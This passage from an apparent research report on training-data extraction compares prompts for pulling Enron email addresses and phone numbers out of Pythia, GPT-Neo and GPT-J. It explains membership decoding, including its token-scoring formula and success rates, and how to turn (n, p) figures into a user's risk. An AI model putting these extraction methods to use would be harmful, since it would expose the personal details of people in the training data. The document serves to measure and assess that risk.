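| First twelve words of a training email | 413 | 180 |

For extracting email addresses, an empty header worked nearly as well as real training text, and on Pythia 1.4B it worked better, with 263 addresses against 184. The comparison slightly disadvantages the real text, because the twelve words came from the start of an email that contained an address or phone number somewhere, whereas a standard test of discoverable extraction would use the text directly before the target.

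The models were far more likely to reveal addresses that occurred often in the training data. Across all runs, which produced 315,000 outputs, they revealed 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The share revealed stayed below 1% for addresses with up to 13 occurrences, then rose steeply. Phone numbers followed the same pattern, from 1.4% of those that occurred once to 26.3% of those that occurred at least 46 times. An attack like this is therefore a serious risk to people whose details recur in signatures and quoted replies, but a small risk to somebody mentioned once.

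The attacker also has to separate real details from invented ones. With the sentence prompts, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which only 27 were in the Enron data. With the blank header, about one in 13 of the strings GPT-J wrote were in the data. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that some of the correct addresses may be guesses based on a common pattern, such as a first name and surname followed by the company's domain. A correct guess is not evidence of memorisation, but it still exposes a real address.

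### Passages that are almost ranked first

Some attacks keep the true prefix but choose tokens differently. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, study suffixes that greedy decoding narrowly misses. For each suffix, they count the target tokens that the model does not rank first when given all the true text before them. If one token in a ten-token suffix ranks second and the other nine rank first, the count is 1.

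Their method, membership decoding, tries to recognise the true token at such a point by comparing the model with a smaller one, which has probably memorised less. At each step it takes the 20 most probable tokens and gives each the score

2a / (1.5b + 0.5),

where a is the token's probability under the tested model and b its probability under the smaller one. It then writes the token with the highest score. Suppose the tested model gives a common word a probability of 0.5 and the true word 0.4, while the smaller model gives them 0.4 and 0.05. The common word scores 0.91 and the true word 1.39, so the method picks the true word where greedy decoding would have picked the common one.

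These are the average results for Pythia 6.9B over seven kinds of text:

| Target tokens not ranked first, out of ten | Share of suffixes | Success rate of membership decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 87.1% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 0.2% |

Greedy decoding extracts every suffix in the first row and none in the others. Membership decoding recovers a few of the near misses but fails on some suffixes that greedy decoding extracts. On these averages, it extracts roughly 9.9% of all suffixes, compared with 10.5% for greedy decoding. Someone who ran both and could recognise the right answer would extract about 11.3%.

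Chen and Shokri report that sampling did not do significantly better, but they drew ten samples and kept only the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. An (n, p) test would count a match in any of the ten. If the first nine tokens of a ten-token suffix each have a probability of 0.99 and the last has 0.4, ten samples produce the suffix at least once with probability 99%. Membership decoding is therefore most relevant to an attacker who cannot tell which of several outputs is genuine.

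The paper describes the 89.5% of suffixes outside the first row as partially memorised. That label is too broad without controls, because a good model also ranks the correct token first at many positions in prose it has not seen. The method also needs access to token probabilities and the true prefix, which was more than 100 tokens long in the main tests. It therefore does not extend the risk to ordinary users.

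### Reading an (n, p) figure as a user's risk

For someone who holds the prefix and can sample freely, an (n, p) figure is close to a direct statement of risk. For anyone else, the risk also depends on what they type. If a user picks one prompt and sends it n times, the chance of receiving the passage is

the sum over all prompts of (chance that the user picks the prompt) × (1 − (1 − probability of the passage after that prompt)ⁿ).

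When prompted with its prefix, the Pythia 12B passage with a p_z of 0.162 has a 92% chance of appearing within 14 attempts. If one user in 10,000 has the prefix, those users add about 0.009 percentage points to the average user's risk of extracting the passage. The rest of that risk comes from all the other prompts people might send, and nobody has measured it for real users. The everyday sentences used by Barmina and colleagues suggest that it is small for most passages, but it could still be large for a particular one.

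A low p_z after the true prefix is not enough for a developer to show that a private record is safe, because a different prompt can make the record much more likely. In 1,000 attempts, the Keats continuation has less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing after its prefix alone, but about a 14% chance when the retrieved text comes before the prefix. It is safer to score the record after prefixes of several lengths, with and without other text, and report the highest value.

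The highest value across prompts needs its own controls. If each prompt wrongly flags 0.1% of unseen passages, taking the highest value from 100 prompts could wrongly flag up to 10%. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat the set of prompts as part of the extraction procedure, and require the tester to run the same set on the unseen passages used to set the cut-off.
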